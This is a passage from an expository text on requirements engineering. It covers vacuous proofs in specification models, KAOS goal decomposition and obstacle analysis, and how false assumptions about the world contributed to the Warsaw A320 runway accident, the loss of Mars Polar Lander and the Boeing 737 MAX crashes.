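All three obligations hold. REQ is feasible, since a pump can deliver 18 litres when it is 18 degrees below zero. The sensor gives a reading for every temperature. Acceptability holds because no history satisfies the left-hand side of the implication, which requires the flow at time 3 to be both positive and −18. Logicians call such an implication vacuously true. It has no counterexample, and the same proof would work if the requirement were a million litres per minute.

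Nobody could build a system that behaves as the four relations describe. If the station installed the program, the pump would receive the value −18 and do something, perhaps stop or run at full speed, and either OUT or NAT would be false. Parnas and Madey's defence of the condition doesn't cover this case, because the sensor and the pump both work. The mistake is in the software, which is what the condition was meant to test. An engineer who tried a single reading would notice this mistake at once, but a contradiction that arises only in a rare combination of circumstances is much harder to see.

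Some verification tools now check for empty proofs automatically. Certora's *Common Pitfalls*, part of the documentation for a tool that checks blockchain programs, describes an option that tries to prove each rule a second time, with "false" in place of everything the rule was supposed to establish. If the second proof also succeeds, the first was empty. This check would expose the missing minus sign in the heating system. But it would miss the error if the programmer had got the sign wrong only for temperatures below −30, because milder winters would still provide histories in which all the relations hold.

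### Five artifacts and three conditions

Gunter and colleagues proposed a reference model with five artifacts. Three are the familiar W, R and S. The other two are the program, P, and the programming platform it runs on, M. P and M together make up the machine.

The model sorts phenomena by whether the world or the machine controls them and whether the other can observe them, as in the earlier table for the patient monitor, and gives each group a symbol. The world controls *eₕ*, which is hidden from the machine, and *eᵥ*, which is visible to it. The machine controls *sᵥ*, which is visible to the world, and *sₕ*, which is hidden from it. W and R can mention anything except *sₕ*. S can mention only *eᵥ* and *sᵥ*, the shared phenomena. P and M can mention anything except *eₕ*.

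If the boundary of the polar station's machine is at its registers, the temperature and the flow are both *eₕ*, the input register is *eᵥ*, the output register is *sᵥ*, and the variables inside the program are *sₕ*. W then contains the facts about the climate, the sensor and the pump.

*Adequacy* is the satisfaction argument in symbols. For all values of the phenomena,

W ∧ S ⇒ R.

*Consistency of W* means that the domain assumptions can all be true together. This is easy to overlook when a proof of adequacy fails. Godfrey and colleagues tell their students that one of three things must then be wrong: the requirements are unreasonable, the system doesn't do enough, or the engineers aren't assuming enough about the environment. The third is the easiest to fix, because it only takes another line in W. But an engineer who keeps adding lines may eventually add one that contradicts the others,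 which would make every proof succeed.

*Relative consistency* is about W and S together. One might just require that some history satisfies both, but the program that goes wrong below −30 would pass. The condition has to hold separately for everything the machine might observe. A first attempt would be

for every *eᵥ*: if W allows *eᵥ*, then some *sᵥ* and *eₕ* satisfy both W and S.

This is still too weak, because S may permit more than one response. Suppose the buyer's engineers carelessly write that the software may send the pump either the reading or the reading with its sign reversed. S is then a disjunction, an "or" between the two options. For every reading, one option is compatible with the world, so the weak condition holds. Adequacy also holds, because under W the flow is positive, which rules out the unreversed reading, and the remaining option meets the station's requirement.

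The builder, however, can implement whichever option is easier, which is to send the reading unchanged. The result is the impossible system again, and this time the builder has followed the specification. The proof of adequacy relied on W to exclude the bad disjunct, but facts about the world don't stop a programmer from implementing it.

Gunter and colleagues therefore require S to be safe whichever option the builder picks:

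for every *eᵥ*: if W allows *eᵥ*, then S permits at least one *sᵥ*, and every *sᵥ* that S permits is compatible with W for some *eₕ*.

The careless specification fails this test because one of the two outputs it permits would need a negative flow. It would pass if the engineers removed that output.

### What the buyer proves and what the seller proves

The model divides the work between a buyer, who wants the system, and a seller, who supplies the program. The buyer is responsible for showing that W is consistent, that S is adequate, and that S is relatively consistent with W. The seller has a single obligation:

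for every *eᵥ*: if S permits any *sᵥ*, then M and P together produce at least one response, and every response they can produce satisfies S.

Neither W nor R appears in it, so a seller can do the whole job without learning anything about polar weather. The buyer never has to read the program.

The buyer ultimately wants to know that the installed program will bring about R. That is, if W, M and P are all true of what happens at the station, then R is true as well, or in symbols, W ∧ M ∧ P ⇒ R. Neither party proves this directly, but it follows from their separate results.

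1. Since W is true, the machine's observations *eᵥ* are among those that W allows.
2. By relative consistency, S permits at least one response to them.
3. The seller's obligation therefore applies, and whatever M and P do satisfies S.
4. W and S are now both true, and by adequacy so is R.

The second step is easy to leave out. The seller doesn't have to prove anything about observations to which S permits no response, so the buyer has to rule out that case before relying on the seller's proof.

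This derivation uses adequacy, relative consistency and the seller's obligation. Its conclusion is again an implication, so it too could be vacuous, and the buyer also needs to know that the program and the world can exist together. Relative consistency guarantees that S permits a response to any *eᵥ* that W allows. The seller's obligation guarantees that M and P produce a response that satisfies S, and relative consistency guarantees that this response is compatible with W. The program therefore has a possible behaviour in the real world for every observation the world can present. This second derivation doesn't use adequacy or mention R.

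If W is false, for example because the sensor ices over and reports −5 all winter, neither derivation applies to the station. Under this division of duties, the loss falls on the buyer, who is also better placed to inspect the sensor.

### Who controls what

The formulas depend on the rule that either the world or the machine controls each phenomenon, never both. "For every *eᵥ*" covers whatever the world may do, and the machine must then produce a suitable *sᵥ*. A quantity that both could set would belong in both *eᵥ* and *sᵥ*. Godfrey and colleagues teach a slightly softer version, in which an item at the interface is "generally" not controlled by both.

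The world and the machine often seem to control the same phenomenon. For example, either a nurse or the program might be able to silence the buzzer on a patient monitor. Under the splitting rule that Jackson and Zave introduced in 1995, the analyst records two phenomena, a press of the mute button, which the world controls, and a mute signal, which the machine controls. The analyst then states in W that either one silences the buzzer. When a system both monitors and controls the same quantity, such as the temperature of a room, Parnas and Madey give it two variables and specify in NAT that these are always equal.

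That equality would cause a problem in the reference model if the world determined one variable and the machine the other. Relative consistency would then require the machine to match whatever temperature the world produced, rather than control it. A better model treats the temperature as the world's variable and the heater's on-off signal as the machine's.

Even then, relative consistency can be too strict a condition if the symbols stand for complete histories. Suppose W says that the room never gets colder while the heater is on, and S says that the heater is on whenever the temperature is below 18 degrees. W allows a night on which the temperature falls steadily from 20 to 10, because the heater might be off. But S requires the heater to be on once the temperature drops below 18, and W says the room can't get colder while it is on. Relative consistency therefore fails, although the thermostat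 is good and would prevent such a night. When a machine's outputs affect its later inputs, one has to judge each response by what has happened so far.

Researchers in reactive synthesis, who write programs that build a system automatically from its specification, do reason in this turn-by-turn way. They have met vacuous satisfaction in another form. A synthesis program usually takes assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the system, and must build a system that makes "assumptions imply guarantees" true. In an example from *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), the environment sends requests and the system grants them. The assumptions are that requests keep coming for ever and that the environment never repeats a request before receiving a grant. The guarantee is that the system grants every request at the next step.

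A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification. After the first request, the environment can either make another request without having received a grant or stop making them, and both break an assumption. The implication is then true whatever the system does. In the heating example, the software's output was impossible given the assumptions about the pump and the water. Here the assumptions can hold, but the system's own behavior makes one of them false.

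This might be acceptable against an opponent, but the environment is often the rest of a larger system, which the component should work with. The 2014 paper lists "Be Correct", "Don't Be Lazy", "Never Give Up" and "Cooperate" as aims for a synthesised system, and finds that the standard approach achieves only the first. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) addresses the problem for GR(1), a widely used class of specifications for which synthesis is comparatively fast. It presumes that the environment will meet the assumptions made about it unless the system prevents it from doing so, and excludes any strategy that wins by such prevention.

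### Later revisions

Patcas and colleagues returned to the four-variable model in 2015 and found the gap Gunter and colleagues had reported, and two more. As a formula, the 1995 acceptability condition doesn't require the system to respond to everything the environment may do, so a system that never produces any output satisfies it. A system that sometimes fails to respond also satisfies it, provided its other responses to the same situation are correct.

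They illustrate the latter with software that has to double a voltage of at most 2.49 volts. A converter turns the voltage into a whole number, and the software doubles that number and stores the result in a variable that can hold at most 255. At 2.49 volts, the converter's inaccuracy means it can output 126, 127 or 128. Twice 128 is 256, which doesn't fit. The 1995 condition doesn't rule out this overflow, because it only covers cases where the chain from input to output is complete.

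Patcas and colleagues call the old conditions angelic because they work as intended only if designers and devices always happen to make the right choice. Their replacements are meant to work even if designers and devices make the worst choice. REQ may require only behaviour that NAT allows, and the system must respond to every situation that REQ covers and produce only permitted results. An empty implementation no longer passes unless REQ is also empty.

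They also derive a test for whether any acceptable software exists, which a team can apply before writing a program. For every possible content of the input registers, there must be an output whose possible effects are all permitted in every situation that could have produced that content. They apply the test to a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor if the pressure is too high. The computer must signal a shutdown at 2,450 units or more, and must not at 2,400 or less. Between those values, it must leave the signal unchanged so that a fluctuating sensor reading doesn't switch the signal on and off.

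The converter can be off by five units, so a reading of 2,400 may come from any pressure between 2,395 and just under 2,406. Suppose the shutdown signal is already on. If the true pressure is 2,398, the computer must cancel the signal, and if it is 2,403, the computer must keep it. The program can receive 2,400 in either case, so no program can be right in both. A better converter would narrow the problem without removing it, because pressures just above and just below 2,400 would still share a reading. Rewriting the program cannot fix this, because the fault is in REQ. The requirement needs a tolerance, and Patcas and colleagues use their test to find out how large it has to be.

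Another line of revision concerns layered systems. Both reference models describe one machine interacting with one world, but large systems consist of components that contain further components. *Your 'what' is my 'how'* repeats Easterbrook's point that one level's "how" is the next level's "what", and adds that engineers often start in the middle, with parts they already have, and adjust the higher-level requirements to fit. *Requirements reference models revisited* (Murugesan, Heimdahl and Rayadurgam, 2019) argues that a reference model for such systems has to include the architecture, because the architecture and the requirements change each other. It proposes a hierarchical model and illustrates it with an infusion pump that hospital patients use to give themselves painkillers.

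The designers of such a pump might have a controller limit the doses and a separate motor deliver them. "The motor stops when the controller signals it to stop" is then a domain assumption for the controller's team and a requirement for the motor's team. Such an assumption is safer than one about patients or the weather, because the project can hold somebody responsible for it. But the teams must avoid circular dependencies. If the controller's team promises that the controller will send a start signal once the motor reports that it is ready, and the motor's team promises that the motor will report that it is ready once it receives a start signal, both teams can keep their promises while the patient never receives a dose.

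## 1993 to 2009: goals beyond the software's reach, and assumptions that fail

The painkiller pump delivers a dose only if the patient, the controller and the motor each do their part. From the early 1990s, Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues developed a method called KAOS for deciding who or what should do each part. It starts from a goal for the whole system, meaning the software together with the people and devices around it. Engineers split the goal into subgoals that jointly guarantee it, and keep splitting until each subgoal can be assigned to a single component. A component, which the KAOS papers call an agent, can be a program, a sensor or a person.

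One of the group's main examples is ambulance dispatch in London, where an ambulance should reach an incident within 14 minutes of the first call. Engineers can split this goal into two subgoals. Within three minutes of the call, somebody mobilises an ambulance that is at most 11 minutes away, and that ambulance then arrives within 11 minutes. Engineers find subgoals by asking how to achieve a goal, and find the broader goals it serves by asking why anyone wants it. They can often split a goal in more than one way. For example, a crew can get its orders by radio or on a terminal in the vehicle, and each choice leads to a different system.

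Every split is a satisfaction argument, so a finished model is a tree of these arguments with the system's purpose at the top. Engineers assign each goal at the bottom to the software, to people or to outside devices. Jackson would call the software's goals specifications, although the KAOS papers call them requirements. The goals assigned to people and outside devices are assumptions, because the software can't enforce them.

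Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* reports that by 2004 a university spin-off had used KAOS in about 20 industrial projects, from air traffic control to supermarket discounts. The models for seven of them contained between 56 and 640 goals. Most of the projects did not use formal logic. Customers reportedly found the resulting documents far better than any they had seen before, but van Lamsweerde invented the method and was reporting on his own projects, with no comparison group.

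### Which goals a component can meet

Engineers need a test for when to stop splitting goals. Letier and van Lamsweerde supplied one in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (2002). They call a goal realizable by a component if the component can meet it using only what it can observe and control.

Their example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. Its controller receives a signal from a water sensor and sets a switch. "When the high-water signal is on, the switch is on at the next step" is realizable by the controller. "When the water is high, the motor runs" is not, because the controller can neither observe the water nor control the motor.

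Formally, a component follows a rule that sets the variables it controls according to the history of everything it monitors and controls. A goal *G* is realizable by the component if there is a rule for which

RUN(component) = HIST(*G*).

RUN is the set of all histories that can occur while the component follows its rule, and HIST is the set of all histories that the goal allows. Requiring the two sets to be equal is stricter than requiring every run to satisfy the goal. Under the weaker requirement, a controller that cannot observe the water could satisfy "when the water is high, the switch is on" by leaving the switch on forever, even when the mine is dry. Equality excludes this solution because the goal also allows histories in which the pump is off. Engineers may still replace a goal with a stricter one, as Jackson and Zave did in the turnstile example, but they must do so openly.

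Letier and van Lamsweerde prove that a goal is unrealizable exactly when at least one of five conditions holds.

| Condition | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The component can't observe something the goal depends on | Dispatch software can't observe where an incident is | Record the location, and have someone keep the record accurate |
| The component can't control something the goal constrains | The software can't make a crew set off | Have the software issue an order and the crew follow it |
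| The goal depends on the future | A gate must be open if no train will reach the crossing in the next few minutes | Anticipate the train from an earlier event |
| Outside events can make the goal impossible | No ambulance is free near the incident | Keep one free everywhere, or exempt this case |
| The goal has no deadline | An alarm must sound "eventually" after a patient's pulse becomes critical | Add a time limit |

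The first three conditions match Jackson and Zave's three rules for a specification. The fourth is new and concerns goals that a component can usually meet but sometimes can't, whatever it does. The fifth generalizes Jackson and Zave's observation about a turnstile that must "eventually" unlock. A component can put off such a goal forever, and no observer could say at any point that it had failed.

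### Replacing what the software can't reach

For each condition, Letier and van Lamsweerde provide patterns for splitting the goal. The most common one deals with something the component can't observe. Engineers find an observable stand-in for it and write two subgoals. One is the original goal with the stand-in substituted, and the other is that the stand-in is accurate. A similar pattern replaces something the component can't control with something it can. Once the logic of a pattern has been proved, engineers can reuse it without repeating the proof.

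In the ambulance example, it takes four steps to reach a goal that the dispatch software can meet by itself:

1. An incident form stands in for the incident. A control assistant has to fill in the form promptly and accurately.
2. An order stands in for the movement of an ambulance. The crew has to follow the order.
3. Somebody has to ensure that every location always has a free ambulance within 11 minutes.
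4. A record stands in for each ambulance's position and availability. Somebody or something has to keep the record accurate.

The remaining subgoal is for the software to respond to each new form, within a time limit, by issuing an order to an ambulance that the records show is free and close enough. This goal is easy to test, and it concerns forms, records and orders. The other subgoals now cover everything about injured people and vehicles in traffic, and the third of them would be hard for any ambulance service to meet. Letier and van Lamsweerde remark that writers on formal specification often neglect accuracy goals, even though failures to meet them are known to have contributed to many serious accidents.

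The patterns make each new assumption visible when somebody introduces it. Engineers still have to choose between alternatives and supply the knowledge of ambulances or mines needed to apply the patterns.

### The handbrake

Van Lamsweerde uses a car handbrake to show how such an argument can fail. Releasing a handbrake manually is inconvenient and sometimes unsafe, so the designers want a controller to do it when the driver wants to start. The controller can't observe what the driver wants, but it can read the engine speed, which goes up when the driver presses the accelerator. The argument has four statements:

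- Requirement: if the engine speed is raised, the handbrake is released.
- Specification: if `motor.Regime` is "up", `handBrakeCtrl` is "off".
- First assumption: `motor.Regime` is "up" if and only if the engine speed is raised.
- Second assumption: `handBrakeCtrl` is "off" if and only if the handbrake is released.

The first assumption is about a sensor and the second about an actuator, the device that moves the brake. The first lets us replace "`motor.Regime` is 'up'" in the specification with "the engine speed is raised", and the second lets us replace "`handBrakeCtrl` is 'off'" with "the handbrake is released". The result is the requirement, word for word.

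The derivation uses only one direction of each equivalence. For example, it assumes that the sensor reports every rise in engine speed, but not that it avoids false reports. The specification is also one-sided, so a controller that released the brake permanently would satisfy it. Van Lamsweerde's full tree therefore adds that the brake is released *only* if the engine speed is raised.

This requirement serves the designers' real, higher-level goal, which is that the handbrake is released if and only if the driver wants to start. Deriving that goal from the requirement takes two more equivalences: the engine speed is raised if and only if someone presses the accelerator, and someone presses the accelerator if and only if the driver wants to start.

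Suppose the car is parked on a slope on a hot day, with the engine running and the driver looking at a map. The air conditioner starts, which raises the engine speed. The sensor reports "up", the controller sets its output to "off", and the brake releases.

All four statements in the original argument are true. The sensor and actuator worked, the controller met its specification, and the requirement holds, since the engine speed was raised and the brake was released. The false statement is the designers' higher-level assumption that only the accelerator raises the engine speed. A team that had started from "if the engine speed is raised, the handbrake is released" would have had a sound proof from true premises, but the car would still have rolled downhill. That starting statement is about the world, so it qualifies as a requirement, but nobody wants it for its own sake. Asking why anyone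 would want it leads to the driver's wish and to the assumption that failed.

### Two repairs

One of van Lamsweerde's repairs adds an exception, so that the brake is released if and only if the engine speed is raised "and not AirCo". This keeps the automatic release, but the new condition is ambiguous. If it means that the air conditioning is off, a driver who sets off with it running will press the accelerator and find the brake still on. If it means that the air conditioning didn't cause the rise, the controller has to distinguish two causes of the same reading. The exception also covers only one cause. Many engines idle fast after a cold start, so the car might still roll away then.

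The alternative is to have the driver press a button or give a spoken command, rather than infer from engine speed what the driver wants. The air conditioner, the cold start and any unforeseen cause of a fast engine then no longer matter. The new assumption is that the driver presses the button when, and only when, they want to start moving. This can fail too, for instance if a child presses the button, but a button press indicates the driver's wish much more directly than engine speed does. The button is less convenient because the driver again has to do something to release the brake, but it looks like the better choice for a device that can let a car roll into traffic.

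The available repairs depend partly on what kind of statement has failed. Besides expectations and domain hypotheses, such as the two behind the patient monitor, van Lamsweerde recognises domain properties, which always hold because of natural laws or physical constraints.

| Kind of statement | Example | What a team can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The handbrake is released when the engine speed is raised | Negotiate it, weaken it or replace it |
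| Expectation | Drivers press the accelerator when they want to start | Write instructions, train people, or stop relying on them |
| Domain property | The engine speed goes up when the air conditioner starts | Design around it |
| Domain hypothesis | Nobody uses the handbrake below −50 degrees | Check it, and keep checking |

The designers treated "The engine speed is raised only if someone presses the accelerator" as a property, but it was a hypothesis. They could have caught the mistake on paper by comparing this hypothesis with the true property about air conditioning. Together, the two imply that the air conditioner starts only while someone is pressing the accelerator, which is false because, as most drivers know, it can also start in a parked car when nobody is pressing the accelerator.

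### Obstacle analysis

Missing requirements are among the major causes of software failure, and Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, trace many of them to poor anticipation of what could go wrong. Obstacle analysis is a procedure for anticipating it. An obstacle is a condition in the world that makes a goal or an assumption false. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, define it by two conditions. The obstacle *O*, together with what the engineers know about the domain (Dom), must imply that the goal *G* is false:

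*O* ∧ Dom ⇒ ¬*G*.

And *O* must be consistent with Dom, since otherwise an impossible event would count as an obstacle to everything.

They took the idea of an obstacle from Colin Potts, who had looked for obstacles informally by imagining scenarios. Their own procedure is more systematic:

1. Negate a goal or an assumption, preferably one at the bottom of the tree. High-level goals have vague obstacles, and it is easier to work out in detail what people want than what they don't want.
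2. Search the domain knowledge for conditions that would make the negation true.
3. Check that each condition can actually occur, for example by describing a sequence of events that leads to it.
4. Ask domain experts how likely and how serious it is, and break it down into finer causes if they need more detail to answer.
5. Resolve the obstacles that matter, and repeat the analysis for any goals this adds.

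For the handbrake, the negated assumption is "at some time, the engine speed is raised and nobody is pressing the accelerator". The engineers look for anything known to raise the engine speed and find that the air conditioner does. This can happen in a parked car in summer, and van Lamsweerde rates the case as critical and very likely.

Engineers can also look for obstacles by working backwards from the conditions necessary for a goal. Each condition they can name gives at least one candidate obstacle. Suppose a meeting-scheduling program has the goal that people attend if they are invited, know about the meeting and find the date convenient. The negation of this goal is that somebody for whom all three are true never attends. Nobody can attend a meeting that doesn't take place, so one obstacle is a meeting postponed indefinitely. People also need to be free on the day, so another is a last-minute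 impediment. They must also have the right date in mind, so a third is a participant who believes the wrong date.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier also offer a checklist that takes less work, for teams that don't want to use formal logic. If a component depends on information, the information may be missing, late, out of date or corrupted, or the component may confuse two units or two similar objects.

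There is usually more than one way to resolve an obstacle. In London, the dispatch system sent a printed order to an ambulance station, and the crew sometimes took a different ambulance from the one that the system had chosen. The system's records were then wrong about both vehicles. Van Lamsweerde and Letier list several remedies:

- The crew reports the change by radio, and an operator corrects the records.
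- The station prevents an ambulance from leaving without an order.
- The printed order no longer gives the location of the incident, which appears only on the terminal in the chosen ambulance.
- The system sends an order to the station and leaves the choice of vehicle to the crews.
- Managers reward crews for taking the right vehicle, or penalise them for taking the wrong one.

The first remedy accepts the obstacle and limits the damage. The last makes the obstacle rarer, and the third makes it almost impossible. Van Lamsweerde and Letier consider the third quite risky if the terminals are likely to break down, because a crew with a broken terminal wouldn't know where to go. Under the fourth, the software never chooses a vehicle, so taking another vehicle is no longer a mistake. Engineers can choose this remedy only while they are still deciding what the software should do, which is van Lamsweerde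 and Letier's main reason for doing the analysis early instead of leaving it to programmers.

They tested the procedure on the London system, which had failed twice in October and November 1992. The obstacles they generated covered the problems that occurred in those failures and many others that could have occurred. However, they had reconstructed the system's goals from the official inquiry into the failures and knew what had gone wrong, which weakens the evidence. Their other test used the meeting scheduler, for which Potts had found 17 obstacles informally. The formal method reproduced all 17 and added about a dozen. This suggests that a systematic search finds more than scenarios alone, although neither test shows how it would perform on a new system whose failures are still unknown.

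### Goals that hold most of the time

Resolving every obstacle is often impossible or too expensive. British standards required an ambulance to arrive within 14 minutes in 95% of cases, and London's ambulances did so in 80%. The realizability test and obstacle analysis treat a goal as either met or not met. *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2004) added a way to calculate how often a system would meet its goals.

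Some teams already scored designs by giving each goal a weight and a degree of satisfaction. Letier and van Lamsweerde object that nobody can say what it means for "fast intervention" to be satisfied to degree 0.7, and that even after the system is running, nobody can check whether the number was right. They attach measurable quantities to each goal instead. For the ambulance goal, one of these is the response time, and the engineers connect it to quantities lower in the tree by an equation:

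response time = mobilisation time + expected driving time + delay on the way.

If an ambulance takes two minutes to mobilise, drives for nine minutes and loses one minute in traffic, it arrives after 12 minutes. If it fails to arrive, the dispatchers find out five minutes after it was due, and a second ambulance takes another 12 minutes, the response time in the model is 12 + 5 + 12 = 29 minutes. With estimates of how these times vary and how often ambulances fail to arrive, engineers can calculate the share of calls that meet the 14-minute limit. They can then compare designs and judge how much the problems found by obstacle analysis matter.

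The calculation assumes that the quantities at the bottom of the tree are independent. In the mine, one goal was to start the pump when the water was high, and another was to sound an alarm if the pump failed and the mine flooded. If each fails once in a thousand floods and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million floods. But Letier and van Lamsweerde checked their own design for shared quantities and found that the pump and the alarm relied on the same water sensor. If that sensor causes the failures, both fail together once in a thousand floods.

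The method did not solve the problem in practice. Van Lamsweerde reported the same year that several industrial projects lacked a simple but precise way to reason about goals met in only a certain percentage of cases. In his later review of Jackson's work, he still found little support for such goals.

### Monitoring assumptions while the system runs

An assumption can be true when engineers check it and become false later. In 1995, Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed monitoring requirements and the assumptions behind them while a system runs, so that people or the system itself can respond when one fails. In *Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals*, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde later combined this monitoring with obstacle analysis and probabilities, because the conditions around a system keep changing and how often the system meets its requirements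 depends on how often adverse conditions occur.

The ambulance system assumes that an ambulance's remaining travel time should keep getting shorter until it arrives. Van Lamsweerde and Letier had used this assumption to derive the obstacle of an ambulance that has stopped or is going the wrong way. A system that tracks its vehicles could check the assumption every minute and alert a dispatcher if it fails.

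Monitoring is harder for the handbrake. The designers assumed a link between engine speed and the driver's wish because the controller can't observe the wish, and for the same reason the controller can't directly check the link. It would need separate evidence, such as the driver braking hard a second after the handbrake releases. That evidence comes after the car has started to move, so it could help the manufacturer improve the next model but would do little for this driver.

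### The limits of the search

Engineers naturally want to know when they have found every obstacle. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call a set of obstacles complete if the goal must hold whenever none of them occurs:

¬*O*₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬*O*ₙ ∧ Dom ⇒ *G*.

They stress that this is relative to what the engineers know about the domain, and illustrate it with an airliner whose wheels did not turn on a wet runway. The handbrake has the same problem. Suppose the team writes down that only the accelerator and the air conditioner can raise the engine speed. The team can then prove that the air conditioner is the only obstacle to the assumption about the accelerator. The proof is valid, but the brake still releases after a cold start. The procedure can find new combinations of the facts the team has written down, but it can't supply missing ones. Talking to mechanics and drivers would probably reveal more than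 further logical analysis.

The engineers must also decide how much of the world to describe. Jackson advised keeping to the subject matter of the problem, so a team working on a handbrake would reasonably leave out the air conditioning. Van Lamsweerde points out that this would have excluded what released the brake. Including everything in the car isn't practical either. He asks whether the designers should look beyond the car and consider a thief who releases the brake, since security has to account for people who try to make the assumptions false. Systems that rely on outside services are even harder to delimit, because those services can appear, change or vanish, and the machine has no control over this.

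## Accidents and fault records since 1993: software that met its specification

Jackson's example of the airliner whose wheels did not turn on a wet runway comes from a real accident. On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, and one of its six crew and one of its 64 passengers died. Jackson used the case to show how a program can meet its specification while an assumption about the world fails. The official account, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), broadly supports him. But the assumption that failed was not the one he described, and the commission placed most of the blame on the crew.

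### Nine seconds on the runway

A cold front was crossing the airport as the Airbus A320 approached. Two aircraft that landed before it had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew followed Lufthansa's manual and flew about 20 knots faster than normal. The tower told them to expect a moderate wind that would have come partly from ahead. By the time they landed, in heavy rain, the wind had shifted to a tailwind of 18 knots, above the aircraft's limit of 10.

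The A320 slows down on the ground in three ways. Spoilers rise from the wings and reduce their lift, which presses the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' air forwards, and brakes slow the wheels. Because deploying the spoilers or reversers in flight could cause a crash, the aircraft's computers kept both locked until sensors in the landing gear indicated a landing.

| Device | What the computers required | When it took effect, after the right wheels touched |
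|---|---|---|
| Spoilers | A load of at least 6,300 kg on each main shock absorber, or wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots | Fully raised after 11 seconds |
| Thrust reversers | A load of at least 6,300 kg on each main shock absorber | Full power after 14 seconds |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both sides turning faster than a reference speed | After about 13 seconds |

The pilot had banked slightly to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings still carried much of the weight, so the left shock absorber did not compress until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In the meantime the pilot pressed the brake pedals without effect and asked the captain in the other seat for help. Neither could override the locks on the spoilers and reversers. Raising the spoilers would have pressed the left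 wheels down, but the computers would raise them only after the left wheels were pressed down. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

### Jackson's version and the commission's

Jackson simplified the case to the reversers and the wheels. In his version, the requirement (R) is that reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. The commission's description of the reversers fits the same requirement, but with a different specification and a different false assumption.

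| | Jackson's version | The reversers in the official report |
|---|---|---|
| S | The machine enables reverse thrust if and only if it receives pulses from the wheel sensors | The machine unlocks the reversers if and only if both shock absorbers signal a load |
| False part of W | If the aircraft is moving on the runway, its wheels are turning | If the aircraft is moving on the runway, both shock absorbers carry at least 6,300 kg |
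| Why it was false | Aquaplaning: the tyres slid on a film of water | The wings still produced lift, and the aircraft landed on one side first |

Jackson's simplified version has some basis in fact. Wheel speed controlled the brakes and could have released the spoilers, and the Main Commission thought that aquaplaning probably began early in the landing. But an engineer who knew only this version might propose measuring the weight on the wheels instead of their rotation, and the reversers already worked that way.

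The larger difference is that the commission named the crew's "incorrect decisions and actions" as the cause. The crew did not react to the tailwind shown on their instruments. They had switched off the weather radar, and they touched down far along the runway when they could still have climbed away and tried again. The commission treated the braking logic as a further influence, along with Lufthansa's manual, which let pilots add 20 knots but did not explain how to calculate the longer landing distance.

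Leyman (1996) complained in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* that much of the discussion of such accidents lacked the numbers needed to judge how much the software mattered. A rough estimate from the commission's figures is that the aircraft would have stopped somewhere in the last 100 metres of the runway if it had slowed from its first contact at the average rate it achieved after the second. The delay therefore probably made the landing fatal, but only because the speed and the tailwind had already used up the rest of the margin.

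The crew's decisions and the braking logic are compatible explanations. The assumption about the shock absorbers was reasonable for an aircraft landing at its normal speed and within its wind limit, and this A320 had completed more than 6,700 flights. That assumption partly depended on another, that pilots do not land with a tailwind above 10 knots, which is the kind van Lamsweerde calls an expectation. The commission asked the manufacturer to study an emergency override, which would have relied on pilots not to use it in the air.

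### Mars Polar Lander

Unlike the computers in Warsaw, which failed to register a real landing, Mars Polar Lander probably registered a landing that had not happened. NASA lost the lander in December 1999. It was designed to descend on its engines and shut them down when it detected touchdown, using a sensor in each of its three legs.

- R: the engines stop when, and only when, the lander has reached the ground.
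- S: below a height of about 40 metres, the machine stops the engines if a leg sensor has signalled contact in two consecutive readings.
- False part of W: a leg sensor signals contact in two consecutive readings only if the leg is touching the ground.

A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory concluded in 2000 that Mars Polar Lander most probably crashed because its software cut the engines too early. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the jolt could make a sensor signal contact for a moment. In the board's account, the software stored that signal as a touchdown and cut the engines when the radar reported 40 metres, so the lander fell the rest of the way. Nobody could confirm this because the lander sent no data during its descent.

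Some engineers on the project had known about the false signals. The requirements prohibited using the sensor data until late in the descent, but they did not give the reason. The programmers wrote software that read the sensors throughout the descent and acted on the result only near the ground, which arguably complied with the wording. If the requirements had included the sentence "the sensors may signal contact when the legs unfold", a programmer would have known to discard anything stored before the last 40 metres. Following Jackson and Zave's advice to write down W as well as S might have saved the spacecraft.

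### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft had a program called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle between the nose and the oncoming air was too high. MCAS took this angle from a single sensor. On both flights the sensor gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

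The obvious candidate for the false assumption is that the sensor reading was correct. But Boeing had considered a false reading in its safety assessment, and relied on the pilots to deal with the consequences. For the safety of the aircraft, the argument ran roughly as follows:

- R: a false sensor reading does not make the crew lose control of the aircraft.
- S: if the sensor reading is above a threshold, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, the machine moves the stabiliser to push the nose down.
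- False part of W: pilots recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser within seconds and counteract it.

Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about the pilots had followed the industry's guidelines but were wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested these assumptions by moving the stabiliser while pilots flew a simulator, without simulating the failed sensor that would cause the movement. In the real aircraft, the failed sensor also made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree and set off a stall warning that shook the control column. The crews had to find one problem among several alarms, a task the pilots in the simulator did not face.

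So Boeing did check this assumption, but under easier conditions than those in which it had to hold. The assumption was also about what pilots would do, yet Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. The later redesign made MCAS rely less on the crew. It now compares two sensors and can no longer push the nose down further than the pilots can pull it back up.

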